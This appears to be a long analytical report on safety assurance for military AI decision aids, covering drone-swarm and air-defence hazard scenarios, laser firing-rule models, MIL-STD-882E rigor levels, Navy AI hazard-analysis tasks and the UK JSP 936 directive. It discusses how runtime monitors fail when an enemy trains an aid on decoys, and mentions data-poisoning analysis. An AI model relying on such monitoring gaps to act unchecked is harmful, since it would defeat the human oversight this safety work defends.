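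None of the three scenarios ends with the loss of a friendly aircraft. The list for the generic engagement includes mistaking a friendly for a threat, but no fault tree covers this error, even though the third scenario has Patriot batteries and American fighters in the same airspace, as in Iraq in 2003. Cruz and colleagues write that attacking a harmless drone swarm may not be a safety concern in itself, and that the danger lies in enemy retaliation. That is fair for drones, but the same classification error against an airliner would immediately be a mishap.

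### Four ways to make an aid safer

Johnson and colleagues sort the possible remedies into four strategies. One is inherently safe design, which means removing a hazard at its source. They suggest making a learned model simple enough for its designers to understand and leaving out variables with no causal link to the answer. In the destroyer's case, designers who could see that the model relied on the size of the swarm might have removed that variable, since a small swarm can also carry explosives.

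A safety reserve is a margin, as when an engineer who expects a bridge to carry 20 tonnes builds it to carry more. Johnson and colleagues apply the term to checking that training data are accurate, representative and sufficient, and to allowing enough time for training. These are good practices, but they aren't margins in this sense. A closer equivalent would be to treat a swarm as possibly hostile unless the model's score for "harmless" is well above the level that testing showed to be enough.

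A system with safe failure causes no harm when it stops working properly. The methods for achieving this are manual override, outputs that the crew can understand, and what Johnson calls metacognition. Procedural safeguards are the measures an organisation takes around the software, including audits, training, posted warnings and continued evaluation.

Metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, is the most ambitious of these ideas. Here it means monitoring software that runs alongside the aid. The monitor estimates how uncertain the aid's inputs and outputs are and checks for situations unlike those in training. When it detects a likely failure, it alerts the operators and switches the system to manual mode. Johnson lists 14 such capabilities, including anomaly detection, predicting poor performance, and keeping a record of past failures. The study's poster extends the idea to software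 that would detect operators' mistakes, inattention or fatigue.

Such a monitor is a better defence against unfamiliar situations than against deception. If the destroyer had one and the new swarm flew in a formation new to the aid, the monitor could flag it for an officer to check. But the attack in the scenario succeeds because the swarm resembles earlier harmless ones, and an enemy who has trained the aid on decoys will deliberately keep that resemblance. The aid would then be wrong with high confidence, and the monitor would have nothing unusual to detect.

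Handing control back to people is also a problem. Johnson and colleagues want more automation when time is short, while metacognition returns the decision to people when the aid is unsure. A fast, complex attack meets both conditions, so the two aims conflict. Hawley's crews, who had long stretches of boredom and little practice, would receive control with little time to act. Cruz and colleagues open their report with a story in which control passes from people to the aid. A junior officer sees a warning of an inbound missile, doubts it and telephones his captain, and the aid fires the ship's laser by itself when the missile crosses a preset threshold. The story ends well because the missile was real. Any rule for safe failure must specify how many seconds must remain for a handover to count as safe, and what the system does when fewer remain. Johnson's slides give no test results for metacognition,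 so for now it is a design proposal.

### Shooting at a swarm of drones

In a separate master's thesis at the school, supervised by Johnson, Edwards (2021) did test a much smaller aid in simulation. *Simulated Laser Weapon System Decision Support to Combat Drone Swarms* used a wargame in which a single ship with a laser fights drones at distances under five kilometres. A laser has to stay on one drone until it has burned through, so the order of targets matters. The ship's rule was either to shoot the nearest drone first or to shoot the armed drones first.

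According to Johnson's slides, the ship won 106 of 161 simulated fights (66 per cent) with the nearest-first rule and 100 of 112 (89 per cent) with the armed-first rule. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, which has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 14 to 33 percentage points if the two rules faced similar swarms. But the armed-first rule requires the ship to know which drones are armed, and the aid got that wrong in the destroyer scenario.

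Edwards then trained models to predict whether the ship would win, given the types and numbers of drones and the firing rule. An aid could run such a model once for each rule and recommend the rule with a predicted win. Johnson's slides report three sets of predictions, each covering 35 nearest-first fights and 34 armed-first fights.

| | Correct, nearest first (of 35) | Correct, armed first (of 34) | Correct in total (of 69) | Predicted wins that were losses |
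|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 27 | 33 | 60 | 1 |
| Set 2 | 29 | 32 | 61 | 3 |
| Set 3 | 30 | 27 | 57 | 5 |

The last column matters most because a wrong prediction of a win gives the crew a reason to carry on with a plan that will sink the ship. After a wrong prediction of a loss, the crew may waste a missile or call for help it did not need. Set 2 has the most correct answers but wrongly predicts a win three times, compared with once for Set 1, so a buyer who compared only total accuracy would choose the worse model.

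Edwards calls a predicted win that turns out to be a loss a false positive, while Johnson's slides call it a false negative. Both usages are defensible, because "positive" can mean either a win or a danger. But a requirement that limited "false negatives" to 2 per cent would mean opposite things to contractors who followed different usages, so it should describe the error in full.

The three models were a classification tree, which sorts fights by a series of yes-or-no questions; a random forest, which combines many such trees; and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. If the sets follow that order, the classification tree produced Set 1 and its 33 correct predictions in 34. Edwards's preference for the classification tree is consistent with that order but does not prove it. The thesis reports 96 per cent overall accuracy for the final algorithm,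 with 2.1 per cent predicted wins that were losses. The three sets are only 83 to 88 per cent accurate, so the final figures presumably come from Edwards's further rounds of optimisation.

Getting 33 predictions right out of 34 gives a 95 per cent interval for the model's true accuracy of roughly 85 to 99.9 per cent. A model with a true accuracy of 85 per cent would do at least that well in about one in 36 runs of 34 predictions, while a model with a true accuracy of 99.9 per cent would make at least one mistake in about one in 30 such runs. Over 100 fights, a model at the bottom of the interval would make about 15 wrong predictions, and one at the top would probably make none.

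A further difficulty is that the ship usually won with the armed-first rule. A program that always predicted "win" would have been right in 89 per cent of the 112 fights, or about 30 times in 34, but the crew needs a warning of the rare defeats. If defeats were as common among the 34 fights as among the 112, there were only about four, and the best model missed one. Four cases are too few to estimate a miss rate with any confidence.

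All of this took place inside one game, with no other friendly ships. Edwards notes that turbulence, atmospheric absorption and the drone's material affect a real laser, but the inputs named for the final model do not include weather. As a proof of concept, the thesis shows that a wargame can produce usable training data. It does not measure how much accuracy would fall if the swarm, the weather or the enemy's tactics differed from those in the game.

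Later work has extended the research on laser weapons. Taylor (2021), a Navy lieutenant at the school, defined two mixed swarms and proposed five firing orders instead of two. The US military's media service, DVIDS, describes a study in which Navy engineers had sailors use a simulated laser fire-control aid and measured their trust, workload, speed and number of targets neutralised. The engineers concluded that sailors and the aid performed better together than separately. That experiment is more relevant to safety than Edwards's because it includes the person who accepts or rejects the advice. According to the U.S. Navy's *NPS Develops AI Solution to Automate Drone Defense With High Energy Lasers* (2025), researchers at the school have since used AI to classify drones, choose where the laser should burn and hold it on that point. These projects all concern lasers against drones, so they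 don't change Cruz and colleagues' risk ratings for the ballistic missile and the conflicting aids.

### How far to trust the ratings

Cruz and colleagues say the risks are "unquantifiable" because the systems are hypothetical. They graded the risks from experience and recommend numerical analysis once real aids exist. This is acceptable, because waiting for failure data would mean waiting until the design was fixed, and a list of ways the aids could fail is useful even if the grades are guesses.

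The grades are hard to rely on, though. An error in the aid's handling of a misfire is rated high risk in the discussion of the missile scenario but moderate in the table that summarises it. In the final chapter, the severity of the crew's distrust is four out of five in the text but two in the chart. Cruz and colleagues also averaged the failures in each scenario to get an overall rating, which was moderate for the nuclear missile. With an average, adding a few minor failures to the list makes a scenario look safer. Safety engineers would normally rate a scenario by its worst credible path.

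Cruz and colleagues rate user error as very likely but minor in impact, because the AI will be making the recommendations. The Patriot record contradicts the assumption behind this rating. If the crew is there to catch the aid's mistakes, a crew error is serious when the aid is wrong. Their discussion of the Vincennes warns against overreliance, but it attributes the false fighter label to Aegis, whereas Fogarty's inquiry found that the system's data were correct and that the crew had misreported them.

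Part of the trouble is that Cruz and colleagues graded risks with NIST SP 800-37, a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for managing security and privacy in information systems. They also consulted MIL-STD-882E, the US military safety standard, whose software guidance assigns a level of rigor to each hazardous function. The NIST framework suits hazards such as insider threats, weak passwords and lost backups, and many of the paper's mitigations are firewalls, audits and access controls. It does not naturally cover a classifier that is fully protected against intruders and runs exactly as its designers intended, but still labels an airliner hostile.

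Many of the mitigations are so broad that nobody could be shown to have failed them. An appendix lists "programming" as the remedy for 18 entries, including a faulty algorithm, a wrong impact calculation and distrust between aids. Other entries call for "proper algorithms" or "real-time communication". Johnson's 2022 slides sensibly list developing AI safety requirements as a mitigation for the earliest design phase, but the requirements themselves still have to be written.

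### Two mitigations as requirements

For the drone swarm, "programming to use proper algorithms" could become a test on attacks the developers have never seen. An independent team prepares 300 simulated attacks with swarm sizes, formations and approach routes withheld from training, some of them copied from harmless surveillance flights. At least 30 seconds before the drones in each attack can hit the ship, the aid must either recommend engagement or report to the officer that it cannot classify the swarm. It must also stay silent for at least 270 of 300 harmless swarms.

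The numbers are illustrative. Passing the first half would give 95 per cent confidence that the aid misses fewer than one in 100 attacks of the kinds tested. That confidence would not extend to kinds of attack the independent team had not thought of, and the team would need to add new kinds of attack to the test as the enemy changed tactics.

For the airfield, "algorithms in place to accommodate multiple recommendations" could become a rule about who has authority to decide. When the two aids recommend different targets for the same interceptors, both screens must show the conflict within two seconds and name the officer who decides. If that officer has not decided by 20 seconds before the last chance to fire, the decision passes to the base's air-defence commander. Examiners stage 60 conflicts with real crews and break the link between the two headquarters partway through 20 of them. In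 every trial, either the named officer or the commander must decide in time, and both headquarters' logs must record the same officer as having decided, unless the broken link prevented it.

This would show whether the disagreement reached a person with the authority and enough time to settle it. Examiners would have to score separately whether the officers chose well.

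## The US weapon software safety standard and machine learning

Cruz and colleagues graded their hazards with an information security framework, but the US military has its own method for weapon software. Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), engineers grade each software function by the harm it could contribute to and the control it has over that harm. The grade determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test it. The method suits conventional code, but one of the analyses reveals little about a trained neural network.

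### The version in force

The standard dates from May 2012, and the Air Force published an amendment, Change 1, on 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the amended text as current. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group still had to recommend whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt a standard from outside government. If the Pentagon kept it, the Air Force would publish revision F and later revision G.

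Change 1 added civilian protection to safety reviews of future weapons, according to another briefing by DeLuca and Vega. The mandatory definitions and tables in the 2012 text do not mention machine learning. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, OUSD(R&E), writes in *System Safety Engineering* that the discipline must develop further for AI.

### From a mishap to a risk level

Engineers list the hazards and grade the severity of the mishap that each could lead to.

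| Severity | Any one of these is enough |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A death, a permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million |
| Critical | A permanent partial disability, three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | An injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | A lesser injury, or a loss below $100,000 |

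The standard classifies a single death as catastrophic, so shooting down a friendly single-seat jet gets the same severity grade as shooting down an airliner with 290 people on board.

Probability has five levels: frequent, probable, occasional, remote and improbable. A catastrophic mishap is a high risk at the first three levels, a serious risk if it is remote and a medium risk if it is improbable. A sixth level, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard no longer exists, and training and doctrine cannot reduce a hazard to that level.

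"Improbable" generally means a probability below one in a million, but each program defines its own unit. The rate of Patriot's wrongful firings in Iraq would be close to that limit if counted per chance to observe a friendly aircraft, but far above it if counted per engagement. The same record could support a medium or a high rating, so a safety requirement has to specify the unit before anyone collects the data.

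Engineers should first try to design a hazard out. The next best options are design changes that make a mishap less likely or less severe, then devices that interrupt it, then warnings. Signs, procedures and training come last, and programs should avoid relying on them alone when the mishap could be catastrophic or critical. An aid goes against this advice if its only protection against a wrong label is an instruction telling the officer to check it.

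A designated official has to accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. If the risk is serious or high, a representative of the users must also agree.

### Control categories and levels of rigor

This scheme needs a probability of failure, which the Department of Defense considers "difficult at best" to determine for a single software function. Engineers can estimate how fast a bolt wears out from records of thousands of similar bolts, but a program fails when an input reaches a mistake in its logic, and it usually fails again whenever that input recurs. For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with a software control category, which grades how much control a function has over the hazard, with Category 1 meaning the most control.

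The category and the severity together give a criticality index, which appears in the last four columns below.

| Control category | Role of the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
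| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent safeguards in both cases | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | Informs decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

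Each index has a level of rigor, which is a minimum set of analysis and test tasks. Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires nothing. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, 2018) describes the tasks in detail.

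If a program leaves tasks undone, its manager must decide whether to pay for them or prepare a formal risk assessment for acceptance. The standard rates the risk from missing index 1 tasks as high. An aid can still be fielded without them if the designated official accepts that risk.

### A hostile label with ten minutes or ten seconds

Suppose an aid with no link to the launcher labels an approaching aircraft hostile, and an officer decides whether to fire. If the label is wrong and she believes it, people die, so the severity is catastrophic no matter how long she has to decide.

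In the first case, she has ten minutes, a second radar, her own transponder query and a telephone line to air traffic control. Category 3 fits better than category 4 here. It includes software that "generates information of a safety-critical nature used to make critical decisions", provided the system has "several redundant, independent fault tolerant mechanisms". The index is 2, and the program does not have to analyse the code. The developer might argue for category 4, because the aircraft is safe as long as she does nothing. But category 4 covers information "of a safety-related nature", and the standard reserves "safety-related" for marginal or negligible mishaps, although its table inconsistently gives category 4 an index for catastrophic ones.

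If the operator has only ten seconds and the aid's display, she no longer has the redundant sources that category 3 requires. Category 2 includes a display of "safety-significant information requiring immediate operator entity to execute a predetermined action", where a software fault "will allow, or fail to prevent, mishap occurrence". This wording suits an alarm, where the danger is that the operator does not act. The danger of a wrong hostile label is that she acts on it, but the fault would lead to the mishap just as directly.

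The aid could also be placed in category 1, because ten seconds may leave the operator no real chance to intervene. But category 1 software must have "autonomous control authority" over hardware, which this aid formally lacks. A note on category 2 includes the assumption that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Read literally, that describes an operator with no time to spare, though the drafters may have meant the reverse. The choice of category has no practical effect here, because both give index 1 for a catastrophic mishap and the program must analyse the code either way.

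The software is identical in the two cases, but the category changes because the officer has lost her other sources and the time to use them. The standard allows for this by defining control "in context with its system behavior". DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Based Mission Software Applications* (2024), an Army safety briefing, uses a simpler scale that runs from assistance in decision-making up to decisions that nobody can override, so the aid would count as assistance in both cases.

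A program that classified its aid at a well-equipped test site would assign it index 2, but the battery that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and no communications suite of its own. A sensible requirement is to classify the aid for the shortest decision time and the fewest sources under which units may use it. If a program uses index 2 instead, the aid should stop showing labels whenever a unit falls below the conditions that index requires.

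### What code analysis can show about a neural network

The ten-second aid needs code analysis. However, Navy engineers Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) conclude in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that a program probably could not complete the index 1 tasks for a machine-learning function.

One method they cite is modified condition/decision coverage, which tests whether each condition in a program's logic can change the outcome on its own. For example, a rule might label a track hostile if it sends no transponder reply, is approaching and is outside the airway. Four tests are enough for this rule. All three conditions hold in one test, and a different single condition fails in each of the other three. If any test gives the wrong label, an engineer can find the faulty line.

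A neural network contains no explicit rule for identifying hostile aircraft. Its code multiplies the inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results and repeats this in layers. Much the same code could run a network that recognises cats. Tests could cover every branch of that code without revealing which aircraft the network classifies as hostile, because that depends on the numbers learned in training. Code analysis can still catch ordinary mistakes, such as feeding in altitudes in metres when the training data were in feet.

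Testing every possible input is not feasible. If a track consisted of just six measurements with 1,000 possible values each, there would be 10^18 combinations. Testing them at a million per second would take about 32,000 years, and someone would have to know the right label for each one. The Department of Defense (2025) warns in its guidebook on testing autonomous systems that black-box AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

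The gap also extends to index 2, which still requires design analysis. Nagy and Sivapragasam record the question of what it means to analyse a network's architecture or design when its developer has only a limited understanding of how it works. Moving from index 1 to index 2 therefore removes one uninformative task but keeps design analysis, whose value is uncertain.

### When an approver counts as an independent check

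Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend giving the function less control until better analysis methods exist. Developers do this by adding a person, or conventional hardware or software, that can catch a wrong output. Nagy and Sivapragasam regard category 3 as the safest category possible for a function that supplies safety-critical information and could contribute to a catastrophic mishap.

A program could abuse this remedy by writing an approving officer into the manual, claiming category 3 and saving the cost of code analysis, while the officer approves whatever appears on the screen. The standard's wording rules this out because category 3 assumes redundant sources of safety-significant information and safeguards that can respond in the time available. An officer who sees only the aid's label does not provide a second source of information.

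Even separate sources can fail on the same aircraft. The Patriot crew in Kuwait could query the Tornado's transponder, but the transponder had a fault, so their second source failed on the aircraft that the software had misclassified. Suppose an aid mislabels one in 1,000 friendly aircraft, and an officer working alone misjudges one in ten. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one friendly aircraft in 10,000. But if the aircraft that confuse the aid also tend to confuse the officer, she might misjudge half of those the aid mislabels, and both would be wrong about one in 2,000.

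A program could test whether crews can check the aid independently by hiding its label. Crews would use their other sources to identify 200 recorded tracks, including some that the aid gets wrong, in the time they would have in combat. If a crew cannot identify those tracks without the aid, it cannot check the aid's labels. Even crews that pass might stop checking their other sources once the label is back on the screen, so the program would also need experiments on how reliably people catch the aid's errors.

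A conventional program can act as the check instead. One candidate is the exception that would have saved Flight 655, which would block the hostile label for aircraft climbing along an airway and transmitting a civil code. Engineers can analyse the rule's source code, and the standard treats software that mitigates a catastrophic hazard as itself safety-critical. However, an attacker could exploit the rule by flying the same profile.

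### Two delivery robots and a mission planner

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the Navy's weapon safety office, funded a two-year project to try hazard analysis on AI functions. The engineers devised a fictional delivery system but modelled its parts on real research at Navy commands. A mission planner chooses the robots and their routes, and two pickup trucks carry two robots part of the way. The robots then walk to one recipient and must arrive together, because the recipient will not wait for the second package. The packages are hazardous, so giving one to the wrong person is a catastrophic mishap.

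Each robot follows satellite-navigation waypoints until it is close to the recipient. An image classifier trained mostly on synthetic pictures then takes over and searches for the recipient's side profile. If the robots were missiles, this would be a coordinated strike on one target.

The mission planner is more like a decision aid. One algorithm uses 17 attributes to sort the situation into one of five classes, and the class determines which statistical summary of past simulations the planner uses. The engineers trained this algorithm on 15,000 samples. Other algorithms estimate missing data, search for the plan that does best in the worst case, and select the routes.

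Nagy and Sivapragasam began with a functional hazard analysis, which identifies the harm each function could cause if it failed and assigns the function a severity, control category and index. They found no gap in this step, because a function's severity and control do not depend on whether learned or conventional software performs it. They added three columns to the worksheet to record whether the function is an "AI type", whether it needs AI and whether it needs to be autonomous. In *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, Devoid and Middendorf call for a bigger change, a specialised safety process for machine-learning components.

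A function counts as an AI type if developers build it from approximations of reality, such as simulated data, or from a sample of the cases it will handle. Even a hand-written decision tree based on interviews with experts would qualify, since the experts cannot describe every case. This broad definition avoids arguments over what AI is, but it requires extra paperwork for some simple programs.

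The subsystem hazard analysis covered causes inside a function. For the planner's sorting algorithm, it considered the effects of corrupted data from a message, a database query or another program. It listed six questions, ranging from whether the model needs extra training data to cope with the corruption to whether anyone can be confident that such data would be realistic. Radar interference of this kind produced the false missile track that led to the F/A-18 loss. When the 2021 paper appeared, the team had finished the design analysis but was still building the software, so the worksheet contained no measurements of these failures.

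### Fourteen tasks in five stages

The project led to a proposed level of rigor for AI. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, lists fourteen tasks across five stages of development. (A CDRL is a contract data requirements list, which names the documents a contractor must deliver.) A program chooses one of five levels of confidence, of which level 1 is the most demanding.

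| Stage | Main work | Levels that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Decide whether the function is an AI type, justify the AI and its autonomy, set requirements for training and test data | All, but level 5 has only the first four tasks |
| Architecture | Review development practices and the planned training data | 1 to 3 |
| Algorithm design | Plan for missing data, choose error measures, analyse subsystem hazards | 1 and 2 |
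| Algorithm code | Check the actual training data, update the accuracy and hazard analyses | 1 |
| Test and evaluation | Test on data the developers have not seen, count each kind of error | 1 to 4 |

The first four levels follow the standard's indexes. Level 2 drops the code stage, level 3 also drops design, and level 4 also drops architecture. In the slides, the headings for levels 3 and 4 leave out task 10, a table that counts how often the model mistakes each class for another, but the lists of testing tasks beneath them include it. A contractor could use the headings to argue that it does not have to count friendly aircraft labelled hostile, which is the figure a safety reviewer most needs.

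### The AI Development Plan

The first nine tasks make up an AI Development Plan. In the paper that accompanies the slides, Nagy describes the plan's five documents, mostly as questions for the developer to answer.

In the justification report, developers explain why the function needs AI. If they can list every input with its correct output, they should write ordinary rules instead. Otherwise, they should check whether ordinary rules could handle some groups of cases. In the airfield example, a rule could classify every track with a correct military transponder reply, leaving only the rest to the classifier. The classifier's errors would then endanger fewer aircraft.

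Developers must also justify the function's autonomy by explaining why a person or a conventional guard cannot check it. Where checks are limited, developers record the model's weaknesses, where its data came from, and whether outsiders will review the data and the success rate. This usefully puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the check, but Nagy gives no criterion for rejecting a poor justification.

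#### Representative data

Much of the plan concerns whether the training data resemble the mission. Nagy identifies unrealistic background noise in synthetic data as a main cause of poor performance after deployment. Developers must show how many operational scenarios they turned into data requirements and how reliable the intelligence behind those scenarios was. Each scenario probably needs at least 50 variations, and Nagy wants between ten thousand and several hundred thousand variations in total. At 50 per scenario, reaching ten thousand would take 200 scenarios.

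Real inputs are also often incomplete. Nagy calls data "missing" when the equipment that collects them fails, and "sparse" when the equipment works but there is nothing to collect. The Patriot battery in Kuwait had both problems. It had not loaded the codes for one transponder mode, so replies in that mode would have been missing. It could send a query in the encrypted mode, but an unpowered transponder gave no reply to collect, which makes the data sparse. The two cases look the same in a model's input unless developers record them differently. Nagy suggests a blank for missing data and a zero for sparse data.

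He also wants the contract to specify what share of training examples should have such gaps. For an air defence aid, the contract could require that at least 10 per cent of friendly aircraft in the data send no transponder reply, and set a separate error limit for that group. The 10 per cent is illustrative, and the actual figure should come from records of real flights.

#### Rare and missing classes

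Nagy recommends about the same number of examples for each class, so that the model does not neglect the rare ones. This helps with rare attackers but distorts the confidence score. Suppose a model trains on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks, and a score of 0.9 is accurate for that mixture. Such a score is then nine times as common among hostile tracks as among harmless ones. Over an airfield where only 10 in 1,000 tracks are hostile, the same score means this:

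(9 × 10) / (9 × 10 + 1 × 990) = 0.083

The chance that the aircraft is hostile is about 8 per cent, although the screen shows 90 per cent. A standard that requires balanced classes should therefore also require developers to correct the scores for the traffic expected in use and check them against that traffic.

A class may also be absent from the data. Nagy gives the example of a model trained only on pictures of cats and dogs that receives a picture of a coffee cup. He expects neither score to reach its threshold, so the model gives no answer. That is too optimistic for many networks, whose scores must add up to one. These networks must divide the total between cat and dog, so either score can be high.

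#### Measuring the data

One of the two measures Nagy proposes is the Training Set Alignment Test. Experts rank the attributes of each class by their importance in operations, and developers rank them by how often they occur in the training data. The test compares the two rankings and gives a score out of ten. One class in the robot project scored 8.3, and Nagy suggests it might be reasonable to expect a score above 5, or even above 7.5.

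The score measures whether important attributes appear often, but not whether their values vary enough. If experts ranked the transponder reply first and every friendly aircraft in the data sent one, the attribute would match its rank perfectly, but the model would learn nothing about friendly aircraft whose transponders had failed.

The second measure uses two ratios for each class. One is the share of attributes that are primary, meaning those the model relies on most. The other is the share of examples that contain primary attributes. If 3 of 12 attributes are primary and 8,000 of 10,000 examples contain them, the ratios are 0.25 and 0.8. The project plots this point on a grid it has already divided into green, yellow and red zones. If the point falls in the red zone, developers must explain how someone or something will supervise the model when unexpected events occur. This sensibly requires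 a stronger safeguard when the data is weak, but a project can avoid the requirement by drawing a large green zone.

#### Readiness for testing

Before any developer uses the data, someone must set aside a random part for testing. If real data are scarce, Nagy would reserve all of them for testing and train on synthetic data. He also wants a record of every version of the model and its data, and suggests using a blockchain (a tamper-resistant ledger) to track who handled the test data.

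Reserving real data for testing is the most valuable of these measures, because a test set drawn at random from synthetic data has the same flaws as the rest. The ledger can show that nobody leaked the test data, but not that the data resemble combat. For radar tracks, the random selection should also keep all the data from each flight together. Otherwise the model could be trained on one minute of a flight and tested on the next.

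### What the tasks establish about failure rates

A program could complete all fourteen tasks without establishing how often its aid will label a friendly aircraft hostile in use. Most of the tasks require developers to justify, discuss or compare something. Some do produce error figures, but Nagy leaves the required success rates for each project to set, so two aids could complete the same tasks and have very different error rates.

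The standard's tasks can reveal faults in software that scores well on tests. In Cruz and colleagues' scenario, the destroyer's aid had learned only from harmless swarms. It could have passed any test drawn from the same data, but a developer who had to list the classes in the data would have noticed that attacks were missing. The tasks are meant to increase confidence in the software and reduce the number of potential causes of a hazard, not to guarantee a failure rate.

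That defence has merit, but the standard's reason for omitting a failure rate applies less well to classifiers. A classifier will be wrong about some share of its inputs even if its code is perfect, and testers can estimate that share from a sample. Nagy wrote in his 2021 slides for the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) that expectations for an AI system need to define a likelihood of success. An estimate of the error rate holds only for the kinds of tracks in the sample, so statistical testing depends on the work on representative data that the tasks require.

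Without an error rate for the aid, engineers may have to assume that it always errs. Smith quotes an instruction in the joint software safety handbook to set the probability of a software error in a fault tree to one if no supporting analysis or assurance rationale exists. Under that assumption, the officer and the other safeguards would have to keep wrongful firings below one in a million friendly aircraft by themselves to reach the improbable level. If tests showed that the aid mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000, the safeguards would have to stop all but one in 1,000 of those errors. Completed tasks might justify a figure below one, but a safety case would have to argue for the specific figure because the tasks do not supply it.

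Nagy concedes that neither his tasks nor a training set can prepare a model for real surprises, such as an unforeseen enemy technology. He expects surprises in any war and warns that they can cause radical failures in networks with many layers. A test sample cannot contain them either, so protection has to come from outside the model, either from a conventional guard or from an officer with her own sources and enough time to use them.

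## British rules for dependable military AI and the safety case

The American tasks specify what work developers must do, but not what error rate the finished aid must achieve. A safety case instead starts with a claim about how safe the system is supposed to be, and its writers then gather the evidence that would justify believing that claim. British policy requires safety cases to cover the risks that AI adds. The main rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936.

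### Whom JSP 936 binds

The directive applies to all ministry staff, including researchers, buyers, trials units and users, from the first idea for a system until its disposal. It applies to suppliers indirectly, because ministry teams must make them show they can deliver AI to the level of confidence its use requires. It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images and software that develops courses of action, but not public search engines, predictive text or low-risk office tools.

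In the directive, "must" marks a duty and "should" marks recommended practice. Two of the provisions most relevant to decision aids are only recommendations. When AI advises an operator, the project should identify what other sources of information exist. When AI supports risky decisions, an expert should carry out additional checks on its output. Under these two provisions, a project could give an officer one screen and no second source without breaching a duty.

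The ministry allows exceptions even to the compulsory rules, a process it calls tailoring. A project that cannot comply with a rule must assess and manage the extra risk. Owners of older AI should comply as far as possible.

The published text of the UK Ministry of Defence directive is version 1.1, from November 2024. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists version 1.1 as enacted, but this is weak evidence that nothing has replaced it. The ministry planned a second part with detailed guidance, including the framework for grading risk, and circulated drafts of it internally.

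In its cover note, the ministry describes the directive as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. Organisations that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. Each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations must also send a senior civil servant, the second permanent under-secretary, an annual statement of AI ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. The directive does not require anyone to publish these statements, and little is publicly known about how many projects comply.

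### Who has to approve a use of AI

Projects grade the ethical risk of each use of AI by its impact and likelihood. The grade determines who must approve it.

| Risk rating | Approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committees for joint requirements and investment |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible for the project, which may delegate the decision |

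The rating depends on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. This is a weakness for decision aids, whose main safeguard is often the officer who checks the advice. An aid that recommends targets might rate as severe if officers followed it blindly. A project that assumes officers will catch the mistakes could rate the same aid as moderate and have it approved within its own organisation, without the outside scrutiny that might have exposed the doubtful assumption. A safer rule would rate the aid as if officers approve every recommendation until trials with real crews show otherwise.

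Projects must refer AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning the use of physical force, to the ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit where the ethical risk "warrants top-level departmental ownership". This rule could cover every use of AI in applying force, or only the riskiest. It is also unclear whether it covers software that only recommends a target.

### Responsibility, data and monitoring

For each agreed context of use, a project must state where people exercise control and who is accountable. It must review both when the context changes. The people who chose the training data share responsibility with the operator because they also contributed to the result.

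The ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain why a model produced a particular output, and relies instead on testing to establish the overall risk. Testing is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to field an aid, but it is less help to the officer who uses it. She has to decide about one vehicle, and she cannot tell from an average error rate whether the aid is wrong about that vehicle. The directive therefore recommends that models report their uncertainty in a form that users can understand.

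Developers must keep separate data for training, for their own tests and for verification by another team. Where possible, they should collect the verification data separately. The directive also allows developers to split a single data set, and recommends checking that each part resembles the whole. This check would not reveal gaps in the original data set, because every part would share them.

The safety and security rules require a hazard analysis that covers failures in the data, and an analysis of how an enemy might poison the training data or mislead the model in use. Developers must record where their data came from and pass on a model's known errors and weaknesses to anyone who reuses it. After an update, they must test old behaviour as well as new. Once the system is in use, someone must monitor its performance and surroundings at an "appropriate" rate, and take it out of use if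 it behaves outside acceptable bounds. Under the directive, each project sets its own rate and bounds.

The ministry also allows a project to argue that AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. This is sensible for a route planner, but for a target aid the comparison needs a stated unit, as Patriot's failure rate did. If an aid has the same error rate per strike as human analysts but lets the force carry out ten times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes will also rise tenfold.

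### How a safety case works

Every safety case has a top claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for all military AI: as long as people use the system within its stated limits, it will do what it is meant to do and add no unacceptable risk, from design to disposal. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues work for the Pentagon's AI office and two American research organisations, so this is not a British rule, but the paper describes the same kind of argument as a British safety case.

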